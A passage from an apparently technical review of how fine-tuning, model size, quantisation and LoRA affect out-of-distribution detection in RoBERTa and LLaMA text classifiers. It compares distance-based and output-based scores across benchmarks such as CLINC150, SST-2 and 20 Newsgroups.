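The three objectives gave similar results on newsgroup posts, perhaps because the batches held only four texts. If batches are random and the 20 classes are equal in size, a text shares its batch with another text from its class only about one time in seven, so the contrastive penalty rarely has a same-class pair to use. Such pairs are common in IMDB, which has two classes, and contrastive training did the most harm there.

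One fine-tuned model, which Uppaal and colleagues trained with the contrastive method of Zhou and colleagues, came close to the frozen one on some tests. With the Mahalanobis score, it had an FPR95 of 0.5% on Multi30K and CLINC150, but it did badly on RTE, at 31.2%. With the nearest-neighbour score, its FPR95 on Multi30K was 85.1%.

Most of these figures come from a single training run. An appendix gives averages over three runs for two of the newsgroup tests, but they match the single-run figures to every printed decimal. Independent training runs would almost certainly differ somewhere, so the appendix is poor evidence that the results are stable.

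### Near-OOD inputs reverse the order

On the near-OOD split of NewsCategory headlines, the frozen model's AUROC was 0.816 with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.550, barely better than guessing, with the Mahalanobis score. The published AUROCs for fine-tuning with cross-entropy are 0.925 and 0.877, respectively.

Those two published figures probably belong to the contrastive model. In the main results table, the cross-entropy and contrastive rows for this test are identical in all eight columns. The appendix's epoch-by-epoch results for the contrastive model match these rows almost exactly, but its cross-entropy results after ten epochs are slightly different (0.924 with nearest neighbours and 0.887 with Mahalanobis). The table above uses the appendix's FPR95 for cross-entropy. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, since both fine-tuned models perform far better than the frozen one.

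The models are still not good detectors. At the usual threshold, each accepts nearly half of the headlines from unknown classes. The frozen model perfectly separates HuffPost headlines from newsgroup posts but barely separates sports headlines from political ones.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the same trade-off some months earlier in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*. They also used RoBERTa-base, but averaged every result over five random seeds. Fine-tuning with cross-entropy raised the average Mahalanobis FPR95 from 29.9% to 81.0% on four background-shift tests, but lowered it from 70.7% to 33.9% on four tests with unseen classes. The trade-off also appeared in BERT-base and in RoBERTa-large, which has 355 million parameters.

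Fine-tuning helps much more on some near-OOD tasks than on others. It lowered FPR95 from 73.3% to 12.3% on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, but only from 87.6% to 64.1% on AGNews, a set of news articles.

Part of the frozen model's weakness comes from the choice of embedding. When Chen and colleagues averaged all token embeddings from the first and last layers instead of using their usual start-of-text token, the frozen model's FPR95 improved from 70.7% to 47.5% on unseen classes but worsened from 29.9% to 36.0% on background shifts. Uppaal and colleagues found almost no such difference, but they compared embeddings only on far-OOD tests that the frozen model already solved.

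### Were the far-OOD tests too easy?

A detector might do well on some of these tests by relying on text length. Chen and colleagues report that newsgroup posts average 289 tokens, compared with 48 for RTE, about 30 for NewsCategory, 19 for SST-2 and 13 for Multi30K. IMDB reviews, which average 230 tokens, are the only OOD texts close in length to the newsgroup posts, and also the only ones that the frozen model did not reject perfectly.

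Length can't be the whole explanation, because the frozen model still caught about 99% of the IMDB reviews. But the near-perfect results depend on using newsgroup posts as the ID data. With those posts, the frozen model's average FPR95 was 0.01%. It was 35.8% when Chen and colleagues used the short sentences of SST-2 as ID data and drew OOD inputs from other tasks, most of them also with short texts.

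Background shifts can also be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues tested toxic-language classifiers with tweets as ID and Wikipedia comments as OOD, and then the reverse. The frozen model's FPR95 was 44.4% in the first case and 73.7% in the second. The fine-tuned model again did worse, at 88.5% and 96.3%, although neither model detected these shifts well.

### Domain clusters and class clusters

Uppaal and colleagues explain the trade-off by how the embeddings are arranged. Pre-training places texts from the same domain close together, so the newsgroup posts form a single cluster, and film reviews or image captions form others. Fine-tuning on class labels then splits the newsgroup cluster into one cluster per class.

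Dispersion is the average angle between the average embeddings of two classes, and compactness is the average angle between a text and its own class average. In the frozen model, the averages of the newsgroup classes are only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lies 4.3 degrees from its class average, so the classes overlap almost completely inside one narrow cone. After one epoch of cross-entropy training, the class averages are 91 degrees apart and a typical post is about 20 degrees from its class average.

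Before fine-tuning, the ID texts lie in a narrow cone, which makes far-OOD detection easy because a text from another domain only has to lie a few degrees outside it. After fine-tuning, the ID texts occupy many separate regions. A far-OOD text fits none of the known classes well, so the model places it between the most similar ones, sometimes close enough to one that the detector accepts it as ID.

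Before fine-tuning, near-OOD texts lie inside the cone. A third measurement, separability, is the mean angle between OOD texts and their nearest class average, minus the same mean for ID texts. For the two groups of NewsCategory headlines, it was 0.14 degrees in the frozen model and 12.2 degrees after one epoch of cross-entropy training. To tell the known classes apart, the model has to represent topic more strongly, which also moves headlines on unknown topics away from those classes.

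Separability explains the far-OOD results less well. With newsgroup posts as ID data and RTE as OOD data, it rose from 26.6 degrees after one epoch of cross-entropy training to 29.7 after ten, but FPR95 also rose, from 22.1% to 28.5%. Separability is an average, so it can rise when most RTE texts move further from the known classes, even if a minority move closer and cause the detector to make more mistakes.

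### How quickly the damage happens

The effects of cross-entropy training over time differ between the three kinds of test. The FPR95 figures below again use the Mahalanobis score.

| Test | FPR95, frozen | FPR95, 1 epoch | FPR95, 10 epochs | ID accuracy, 1 epoch | ID accuracy, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups / RTE | 0.0% | 22.1% | 28.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| IMDB / SST-2 | 0.4% | 25.4% | 61.8% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
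| NewsCategory split | 93.9% | 62.6% | 47.9% | 74.5% | 89.0% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping training early, before detection declines too far. In their example of task-adaptive pre-training on newsgroup posts, the Mahalanobis AUROC for detecting RTE fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten.

Stopping after one epoch is good advice for film reviews, because nine more epochs added only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy and more than doubled FPR95. For newsgroup posts, stopping then lowers accuracy by almost seven points and prevents only a small part of the decline in detection, most of which happens in the first epoch. On the NewsCategory split, stopping early makes Mahalanobis detection worse but barely affects nearest-neighbour detection, which has an AUROC of 0.927 after one epoch and 0.924 after ten.

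A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD inputs to expect therefore can't pick the best stopping point from ID accuracy alone.

The output-based scores moved in the opposite direction. On the RTE test, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rose from 0.757 after one epoch to 0.833 after ten, still well below the Mahalanobis score's 0.945.

### Training only the last layer

Linear probing also protects the embeddings. Developers freeze the pre-trained model and train only a linear output layer on top of it. The embeddings don't change, so distance-based detection works exactly as before.

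The drawback of keeping the encoder frozen is lower classification accuracy. On newsgroup posts, Uppaal and colleagues reached only about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs of linear probing, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning. Guessing among 20 classes would give 5%, so the frozen embeddings do contain information about a post's topic, but a single linear layer could not extract enough of it to match full fine-tuning.

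Linear probing had looked more promising for images. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar et al., 2022) compared it with full fine-tuning on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs of the same objects. On average, fine-tuning was more accurate on in-distribution images (85.1% against 82.9%) but less accurate on shifted ones (59.3% against 66.2%). The exceptions were two shifted test sets that closely resembled the in-distribution data.

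They explain this with a theory of feature distortion, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose the correct rule is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, and pre-training has already produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂. The output layer only needs to multiply this feature by 2. But x₂ is zero in all the training data.

Linear probing learns a multiplier of 2, which gives the correct output for every input. Fine-tuning starts with a multiplier of 0 and adjusts the multiplier and the feature together. The weight on x₂ never changes, because x₂ is always zero in the training data and so doesn't affect the training error. With very small training steps, fine-tuning ends with a multiplier of about 1.25 and the feature 1.6x₁ + x₂. This fits the training data perfectly, since 1.25 × 1.6 = 2, but the model computes 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, which is wrong whenever x₂ is not zero.

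To avoid this problem, the theory suggests training the output layer first and then the whole model. In the example, the multiplier is then already 2 when fine-tuning begins, so there is no error to correct and the feature stays intact. On the image datasets, this two-step method had the best average accuracy on both ID images (85.7%) and shifted images (68.9%).

Early stopping did not work as well. Kumar and colleagues prove that, in their simplified setting, the error outside the training data persists throughout fine-tuning. Even when they chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images, which a developer could not normally do, fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. This fits the newsgroup results, where even one epoch of fine-tuning was too many.

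### Does feature distortion explain worse detection?

Kumar and colleagues measured whether a model classifies shifted images correctly, not whether it detects that they are out-of-distribution. Their theory predicts that fine-tuning moves in-distribution embeddings more than out-of-distribution ones. That could harm a distance-based detector, but it could equally help by moving the two groups apart.

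Chen and colleagues looked for distortion in text more directly. While fine-tuning RoBERTa to classify the sentiment of SST-2 sentences, they repeatedly tested how well a simple classifier could use the embeddings to predict a sentence's length and whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words. As training went on, sentiment accuracy rose, while accuracy on both of these general properties fell, together with the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews. A model would plausibly lose information about length when length doesn't help it judge sentiment, and length separates these two datasets very well. But the evidence is a correlation from a test where length matters more than usual.

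To protect the pre-trained features, they also tried training the output layer first, as Kumar and colleagues propose. This lowered the fine-tuned model's average FPR95 on background shifts from 81.0% to 60.3%, which supports the view that fine-tuning hurts detection by distorting those features. The frozen model was still far better, at 29.9%. The method also raised FPR95 on unseen classes from 33.9% to 41.6%, so it mostly traded worse detection of unseen classes for better detection of background shifts.

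### Using both models

A developer can use the fine-tuned model to classify messages and the frozen one to detect those that are out of distribution. Each message must then run through both models, but with encoders this small, the extra computation is modest.

Chen and colleagues combine the frozen and fine-tuned models' Mahalanobis distances in a score called GNOME. Because the two distances are on different scales, they first standardise each one by subtracting its mean on ID validation texts and dividing by its standard deviation. The score is the negative average of the two results. Over the eight background-shift and unseen-class tests, its average FPR95 was 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. Averaging two fine-tuned models from different random seeds gave 56.1%, so the benefit comes from combining different kinds of embedding, not just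 from using two models.

GNOME usually comes close to the better model on any single test without beating it, so it is useful mainly when nobody knows what the OOD inputs will look like. *ReMaD* (2026) avoids fine-tuning altogether, using statistics of a large model's frozen embeddings for both classification and detection.

### Is fine-tuning itself the problem?

The harm to far-OOD detection seems to come from training on class labels rather than from updating the weights. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT without class labels in two ways. They continued training it to predict hidden words, using the ID texts, and they trained it to distinguish those texts from sentences in books and Wikipedia. The second method uses the book and Wikipedia sentences as a rough stand-in for unfamiliar text, but it uses none of the test's OOD inputs.

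Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) reproduce the results in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. The two methods together improved both kinds of detection. AUROC rose from 0.933 to 0.981 with film-review sentences as ID data and other datasets as OOD data, and from 0.767 to 0.821 on CLINC150's out-of-scope queries.

On CLINC150, a small encoder fine-tuned on intent labels detects near-OOD queries better than a much larger frozen model. Chen and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on the labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.976 with the Mahalanobis score. Barkley and colleagues tested a frozen Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, more than thirty times as many, and it reached 0.903 on a test with the same numbers of supported and unsupported queries. Because this was well above the adapted BERT, they conclude that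 strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. That conclusion is too strong for CLINC150, since the fine-tuned BERT models in their comparison had no intent labels to learn from.

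## Do larger frozen models detect better?

Frozen RoBERTa detects far-OOD inputs well in many tests but struggles with near-OOD inputs. RoBERTa-base is a small model, so a much larger one might separate classes it wasn't trained to tell apart. Liu and colleagues tested this with frozen LLaMA models of about 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. Size made no visible difference on far-OOD inputs, but the largest model did much better than the others on near-OOD inputs.

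One far-OOD test used SST-2 film reviews as in-distribution (ID) data, and the other used newsgroup posts. The near-OOD tests used the Banking and Travel domains of CLINC150, with half of each domain's intents as ID. All figures are averages over five random seeds. Because the models were frozen, the seeds could only affect the data, for example by changing which intents count as known. The results table doesn't show how much the five runs varied, so small differences are hard to interpret.

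### Far-OOD tests leave no room for improvement

The table shows the AUROC of each score on the two far-OOD tests.

| ID data | Model | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 7B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| SST-2 | 13B | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.939 | 0.571 |
| SST-2 | 30B | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.881 | 0.651 |
| SST-2 | 65B | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.776 | 0.544 |
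| 20 Newsgroups | 7B | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.441 | 0.571 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 13B | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.491 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 30B | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.533 | 0.491 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 65B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.616 | 0.508 |

Both distance-based scores reach at least 0.99 at every size, and their FPR95 never exceeds 0.9%. The smallest model is already so close to perfect that these tests can't show whether size helps.

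A comparison with a model below 7B is more informative. Liu and colleagues also tested the much smaller RoBERTa-large, again frozen. It performed as well as LLaMA-7B with newsgroup posts as ID data. With the short sentences of SST-2 as ID data, RoBERTa-large accepted 15.2% of OOD inputs using the Mahalanobis score and 41.4% using cosine similarity, while LLaMA-7B accepted 0% and 0.6%. So LLaMA improves far-OOD detection when the ID texts are short sentences, but the improvement may not come from size, because the two models also differ in design and training data.

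### Why the output-based scores are erratic

The output-based scores show no clear trend with model size. On SST-2, the AUROC of maximum softmax probability rises from 0.905 at 7B to 0.939 at 13B, then falls to 0.776 at 65B. The energy score has an AUROC of 0.368 at 7B, which is worse than guessing, because OOD inputs usually get higher energy scores than SST-2's film reviews. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.632 at 7B but lower it to 0.349 at 30B.

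Liu and colleagues point out that a frozen model often fails to produce a class name. After a review, it could just as reasonably write a summary or continue the text, and after a trivia question, it could write the answer. Both scores rely on the first tokens of the two class names, which may then receive little of the probability. How much they receive depends on the wording of the input as well as on whether the input belongs to the task.

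That small part can still happen to be informative. Text that expresses an opinion probably makes "positive" or "negative" a more likely next word than a trivia question does, which would explain the 0.905. There is no reason for this side effect to grow with model size. A larger model may be better at predicting other sensible continuations, leaving less probability for the class names.

### Near-OOD detection improves with size

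On CLINC150, the smaller models leave plenty of room for improvement.

| ID data | Model | Cosine AUROC | Cosine FPR95 | Mahalanobis AUROC | Mahalanobis FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.896 | 56.8% |
| Banking | 13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.905 | 40.8% |
| Banking | 30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.895 | 47.2% |
| Banking | 65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.951 | 25.5% |
| Travel | 7B | 0.887 | 73.8% | 0.895 | 68.0% |
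| Travel | 13B | 0.922 | 73.0% | 0.942 | 48.5% |
| Travel | 30B | 0.928 | 52.3% | 0.926 | 45.8% |
| Travel | 65B | 0.976 | 7.6% | 0.959 | 18.2% |

Detection with cosine similarity improves at every step up in model size in both domains, but the Mahalanobis AUROC falls between 13B and 30B in both. Liu and colleagues write that near-OOD detection improves as parameter count increases, which is true if you compare the smallest model with the largest, but not at every step between them.

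The Mahalanobis score may be uneven because its covariance matrix gets harder to estimate as embeddings get longer. LLaMA embeddings have 4,096 numbers at 7B and 8,192 at 65B (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023). CLINC150 has 150 queries per intent, so eight known intents provide at most 1,200 examples. With that many examples, the covariance matrix can capture variation along less than 30% of the embedding directions at 7B and less than 15% at 65B.

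Suppose a bank's assistant receives 1,000 messages, 50 of which are banking questions it doesn't support. At the threshold used for FPR95, it wrongly rejects 5% of the 950 supported messages, or about 48, whichever model it uses. With cosine similarity, the 7B model catches about 21 of the 50 unsupported questions and misses 29, while the 65B model catches 40 and misses 10. Even with the 65B model, more than half of the 88 rejected messages are ones the assistant could have handled.

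Liu and colleagues also needed four graphics processors to run the 65B model, compared with one for the 7B model. Fine-tuning the 7B model on the ID data gives about the same cosine AUROC as the frozen 65B model (0.964 on Banking and 0.978 on Travel).

### Is there a sudden jump at 65B?

Liu and colleagues describe the 65B result as a "dramatic performance surge" and cite *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). That paper calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Near-OOD detection doesn't fit the first part of this definition, because the 7B model already has an AUROC of about 0.89, far better than guessing. At most, the 65B result shows that an existing ability improved unusually fast between 30B and 65B.

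Researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the argument of Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) that many of them are products of the metric, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of a fully correct answer rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

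FPR95 can exaggerate changes in a similar way, because it depends on a single threshold set by the lowest-scoring 5% of ID messages. If a few awkward but supported requests get higher scores, the threshold rises and the detector may reject many more OOD messages. On Travel, the cosine FPR95 fell from 73.0% at 13B to 52.3% at 30B, while the AUROC rose only from 0.922 to 0.928.

The AUROC also jumps at 65B, however, and it doesn't depend on a threshold. It has a different distortion, since it can't exceed 1 and so understates improvements near the top. One can correct for this by assuming that the scores of ID and OOD messages follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is then

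d = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For cosine similarity, this gives:

| ID data | 7B | 13B | 30B | 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 1.74 | 1.84 | 1.90 | 2.41 |
| Travel | 1.71 | 2.01 | 2.07 | 2.80 |

The last step is still the largest by far. On Banking, it adds about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.15 for the two earlier steps combined. FPR95 therefore makes the jump look bigger, but doesn't create it.

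### Could training data explain the jump?

Touvron and colleagues trained the 7B and 13B LLaMA models on 1.0 trillion tokens and the 30B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion. The amount of training text therefore can't explain the jump from 30B to 65B.

Other research suggests comparing models by training compute instead of size. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports a sudden rise in reasoning test scores across 19 models, which followed training compute more closely than parameter count. A 14-billion-parameter model beat a 32-billion-parameter one that had trained on a third as many tokens.

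The LLaMA results look stranger when the models are compared by training compute, which is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens. Compute increased by a factor of about 1.9 from 7B to 13B, 3.5 from 13B to 30B, and 2 from 30B to 65B. The largest increase, from 13B to 30B, brought the smallest gain in cosine AUROC in both domains.

The 30B model may be worse at this task than its size would suggest. Without it, d on Travel rises at a nearly constant rate, by about 0.31 per doubling of parameters from 7B to 13B and about 0.34 per doubling from 13B to 65B. The drop in the Mahalanobis AUROC at 30B also fits this explanation. On Banking, however, the gain per doubling still grows without the 30B model, from about 0.10 to 0.25. Four models are too few to tell whether the 30B model is weak or the 65B model is unusually strong.

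Repeated training runs would help. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all of them. It lists "bimodal seed distributions" among the remaining jumps, meaning that runs differing only in their random seed fall into two groups. LLaMA has one published model per size, and the detection tests used five seeds without training new LLaMA models. The results in the two domains also don't confirm each other independently, because they come from the same four models.

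A real threshold is also possible. Du and colleagues, quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), argue that abilities appear once the pre-training loss (the model's average error in predicting text) falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains even with continuous metrics. Touvron and colleagues publish loss curves for all four models, so researchers could plot detection against loss instead of size. But two models on either side of a supposed threshold would be weak evidence for it.

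### Had the models already seen the test?

LLaMA's pre-training data may include CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released in 2019. Touvron and colleagues report that about 67% of the training mixture came from web crawls made between 2017 and 2020, and 4.5% came from GitHub.

The ID and OOD queries in these tests come from the same dataset, so a model could not separate them just by having seen them before. But copies of the dataset pair each query with its intent. A model that had memorised some of these pairs might place queries with the same intent closer together, and larger models tend to memorise more.

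Both output-based scores also improve sharply on CLINC150 between 30B and 65B. The AUROC of maximum softmax probability rises from 0.733 to 0.823 on Banking and from 0.650 to 0.739 on Travel, although it falls on SST-2. The 65B model therefore seems to handle the CLINC150 queries better in general. Either memorisation or a better grasp of what users want could explain this. Testing the models on intent data written after they were trained could distinguish the two explanations.

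LLaMA's results on other tasks don't show a general jump. Between the 30B model (which Touvron and colleagues call 33B) and the 65B model, scores rose by at most 2.2 percentage points on six of eight common-sense benchmarks and fell on the other two. Accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, rose much more, from 35.6% to 50.9%.

### Newer model families

Larger frozen models were also better at near-OOD detection in later tests, although these used models much smaller than 65B. Barkley and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with two detectors. The first averages the embeddings of all tokens in a text and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the average of all ID texts, without using class labels. The second, ReSCOPED, trains a small separate network of about 8 million parameters on the ID embeddings to estimate how typical a new embedding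 is. The language model stays frozen in both cases.

The table gives the AUROC for CLINC150's out-of-scope queries and for a far-OOD test with SST sentences as ID data. It includes BERT for comparison.

| Model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
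| Qwen3, 1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

On CLINC150, both detectors improve with every increase in model size. The largest gain again comes at the last step, but that step ends at 4 billion parameters. Detectors may therefore normally improve unevenly as models grow, and the large gain at 65 billion may not be specific to that size.

On SST, the Mahalanobis score shows no steady trend with model size, and the older BERT model beats all three Qwen3 models. ReSCOPED improves from 0.764 to 0.949, but only catches up with the simpler Mahalanobis score. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. That holds for the two detectors they compared, but it can't be extended to output-based scores, which they did not test on these models.

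Three sizes of DINOv3, a family of image models, showed a similar contrast between near-OOD and far-OOD detection. On two difficult near-OOD tests, the average Mahalanobis AUROC rose with model size, from 0.707 to 0.797 and then 0.887. On a far-OOD test, telling ordinary photographs from pictures of house numbers, it fell slightly from 0.997 to 0.983.

*SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared frozen Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and found that detection generally improved with size. The detector was a linear classifier trained on both ID and OOD examples. The result suggests that larger models' embeddings contain more information that distinguishes ID from OOD examples, but it doesn't show that a distance-based score, which uses no OOD examples, would capture that information.

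### A conflicting result at 7B

In the same paper, Li and colleagues also tested the standard scores on a frozen LLaMA2-7B, the successor to LLaMA-7B, and got very different results on the intent data. The LLaMA figures may therefore not carry over well to other set-ups.

| Score | Banking, Liu (LLaMA-7B) | Banking, Li (LLaMA2-7B) | Travel, Liu (LLaMA-7B) | Travel, Li (LLaMA2-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
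| Mahalanobis | 0.896 | 0.799 | 0.895 | 0.861 |
| Cosine | 0.891 | 0.534 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.720 | 0.890 | 0.584 | 0.912 |
| Energy | 0.722 | 0.887 | 0.637 | 0.920 |

Distance-based scores are clearly better than output-based scores in Liu's results but worse in Li's, where cosine similarity on Banking is close to guessing. The two cosine results on Banking differ by more than five times the whole improvement from 7B to 65B.

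The newer model is unlikely to be the cause, because Liu and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B did slightly better than LLaMA-7B with cosine similarity on SST-2. The two groups may have used different layers, prompts or splits of the intents, any of which could change the embeddings or the difficulty of the test. Li's table may also contain an error, because cosine similarity and energy have exactly the same AUROC (0.4180) and FPR95 (99.74%) on Banking77, which is very unlikely for two such different scores.

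On Banking77, a finer-grained dataset, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC with LLaMA2-7B was only 0.671. Whatever the explanation, a frozen model that does well on a CLINC150 domain may still fail on a real bank's longer list of intents.

### Newer models of the same size

Model generations differ in more than size, so Liu and colleagues also compared three models with about 7 billion parameters each. The table gives each frozen model's AUROC with SST-2 as the in-distribution data.

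| Score | OPT-6.7B | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Cosine | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.413 | 0.905 | 0.917 |
| Energy | 0.571 | 0.368 | 0.516 |

With cosine similarity, the newer models do slightly better, but all three score so close to perfect that the differences mean little. Scores with maximum softmax probability vary far more between the models, which again shows how unpredictable that method is without fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues found the same order, with LLaMA2 first and OPT last, on the harder Banking test, but only after fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether newer models are better at near-OOD detection when frozen.

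*Text-ADBench* (Xiao and Fan, 2025) provides some evidence from anomaly detection, where a detector learns from normal texts and has to flag the rest. It compares versions of LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B that other researchers had already adapted to produce embeddings, using the average AUROC over ten detectors. LLaMA-3 did better on 9 of 12 datasets with one kind of adaptation and the average of all token embeddings. LLaMA-2 did better on 11 of 12 with another kind of adaptation and the embedding of the final token, sometimes by a wide margin, such as 0.927 against 0.635 on one set of Wikipedia entries.

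Switching a detector to a newer model can therefore make detection worse, so developers who do this need to test the new embeddings and set the threshold again.

### Does compressing a model harm detection?

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. At 32 bits per weight, the 65B model takes up about 261 gigabytes. At 8 bits, it takes up about 65 gigabytes and would fit on one of the 80-gigabyte processors that Liu and colleagues used.

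They measured the effect on a frozen LLaMA-7B, with SST-2 as ID data:

| Precision | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
| 16-bit | 0.990 | 0.987 | 0.893 | 0.331 |
| 8-bit | 0.955 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.228 |

Storing the weights in 16 bits barely affects detection. Using 8 bits lowers the cosine AUROC from 0.990 to 0.960, so the share of ID–OOD pairs ranked in the wrong order rises from 1% to 4%. Rounding the weights shifts every embedding slightly, and distance-based scores are computed directly from the embeddings.

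This was an easy far-OOD test, in which ID and OOD texts start far apart. The same shifts could do more harm with near-OOD texts, which lie much closer to the ID data, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They also quantised only the 7B model, so their results don't show whether the 65B model at 8 bits still beats the 13B model at 32 bits, which needs about 52 gigabytes. A developer with a single 80-gigabyte processor would need to know this to choose between the two.

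## What does fine-tuning do to detection in a large model?

Fine-tuning on class labels made RoBERTa-base better at near-OOD detection but worse at far-OOD detection. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, they found the same near-OOD improvement with almost no decline in far-OOD detection.

### Teaching the model to write the class name

Liu and colleagues used generative fine-tuning, so after a film review LLaMA learns to write "positive" or "negative". Training maximises the probability of the correct name. If X is the input text and the name has L tokens, x₁ to x_L, that probability is

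p(name | X) = p(x₁ | X) · p(x₂ | X, x₁) · … · p(x_L | X, x₁, …, x_{L−1})

Suppose the model gives "posi" a probability of 0.8 after a favourable review, and gives "tive" a probability of 0.99 after "posi". The class name "positive" then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.99, or about 0.79. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this product, which is the sum of a penalty for each token. Here the penalties are 0.22 for "posi" and 0.01 for "tive", so nearly all the loss comes from the first token, which determines the class.

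Fine-tuning penalizes the model only for errors in predicting the tokens of the class name, so it doesn't train the model to predict the review itself. The model predicts the first token of the name from the last position of the input, and the distance-based scores use the embedding at that same position. Fine-tuning therefore directly changes the embeddings that the detector uses.

LoRA on four matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers trains about 16.8 million parameters, or 0.25% of the model. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 50 epochs and kept the version with the best classification accuracy on the ID validation set, without using OOD examples to choose it.

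### Which scores improve

The table gives the AUROC of LLaMA-7B before and after fine-tuning on all the ID training data, averaged over five seeds.

| ID data | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.991 → 0.993 | 0.990 → 0.993 | 0.905 → 0.947 | 0.368 → 0.961 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.997 → 0.995 | 0.998 → 0.993 | 0.441 → 0.959 | 0.571 → 0.968 |
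| Banking | 0.896 → 0.958 | 0.891 → 0.964 | 0.720 → 0.936 | 0.722 → 0.930 |
| Travel | 0.895 → 0.980 | 0.887 → 0.978 | 0.584 → 0.942 | 0.637 → 0.948 |

Fine-tuning improves the output-based scores most, because the fine-tuned model nearly always predicts a class name next, which the frozen model rarely did. On SST-2, the energy score rises from worse than guessing to 0.961, but it still accepts 18.9% of OOD inputs at the usual threshold, compared with 0.5% for cosine similarity.

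Fine-tuning improves all four scores on the near-OOD tests. On the far-OOD tests, the distance-based scores had no room to improve, and they get slightly worse with newsgroup posts, where the cosine FPR95 rises from 0 to 0.7%. Liu and colleagues list RoBERTa-large at 0.2% when frozen and 10.7% after fine-tuning, taking the second figure from Zhou and colleagues. The rate rises in both models, but much less in LLaMA. Size is one possible reason, but the fine-tuning methods also differed.

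### A fine-tuned 7B model against a frozen 65B one

A developer can improve on a frozen 7B model's near-OOD detection by using a larger model or fine-tuning the 7B model. With cosine similarity, the two options perform about equally well.

| Model | Banking AUROC | Banking FPR95 | Travel AUROC | Travel FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, frozen | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.887 | 73.8% |
| 65B, frozen | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 7.6% |
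| 7B, fine-tuned on ten examples per class | 0.968 | 15.7% | 0.982 | 7.8% |
| 7B, fine-tuned on all examples | 0.964 | 14.7% | 0.978 | 4.9% |

The fully fine-tuned model is slightly ahead of the frozen 65B model in every column, but the AUROC difference of 0.002 on Travel is negligible. The fine-tuned model misses about 7 out of 50 unsupported banking questions, three fewer than the frozen 65B model.

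The small fine-tuned model performs about as well as the large frozen one even when both use the same number of labelled queries. The frozen detector needs labelled queries because it compares each message with the ID validation set. *Diversity-grounded Channel Prototypical Learning for Out-of-Distribution Intent Detection* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, lists 300 validation queries for the 15 intents in each domain, or 20 per intent. The ten-example version of the fine-tuned model also uses 20 per intent, ten for training and ten for validation.

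The fine-tuned model also sorts 97.3% of supported banking requests correctly, which is the bank's main task, whereas the frozen model would need a separate classifier for this. The frozen model is easier to maintain if the list of intents keeps changing, because the developer only has to store a few new embeddings.

### Would fine-tuning still help at 65B?

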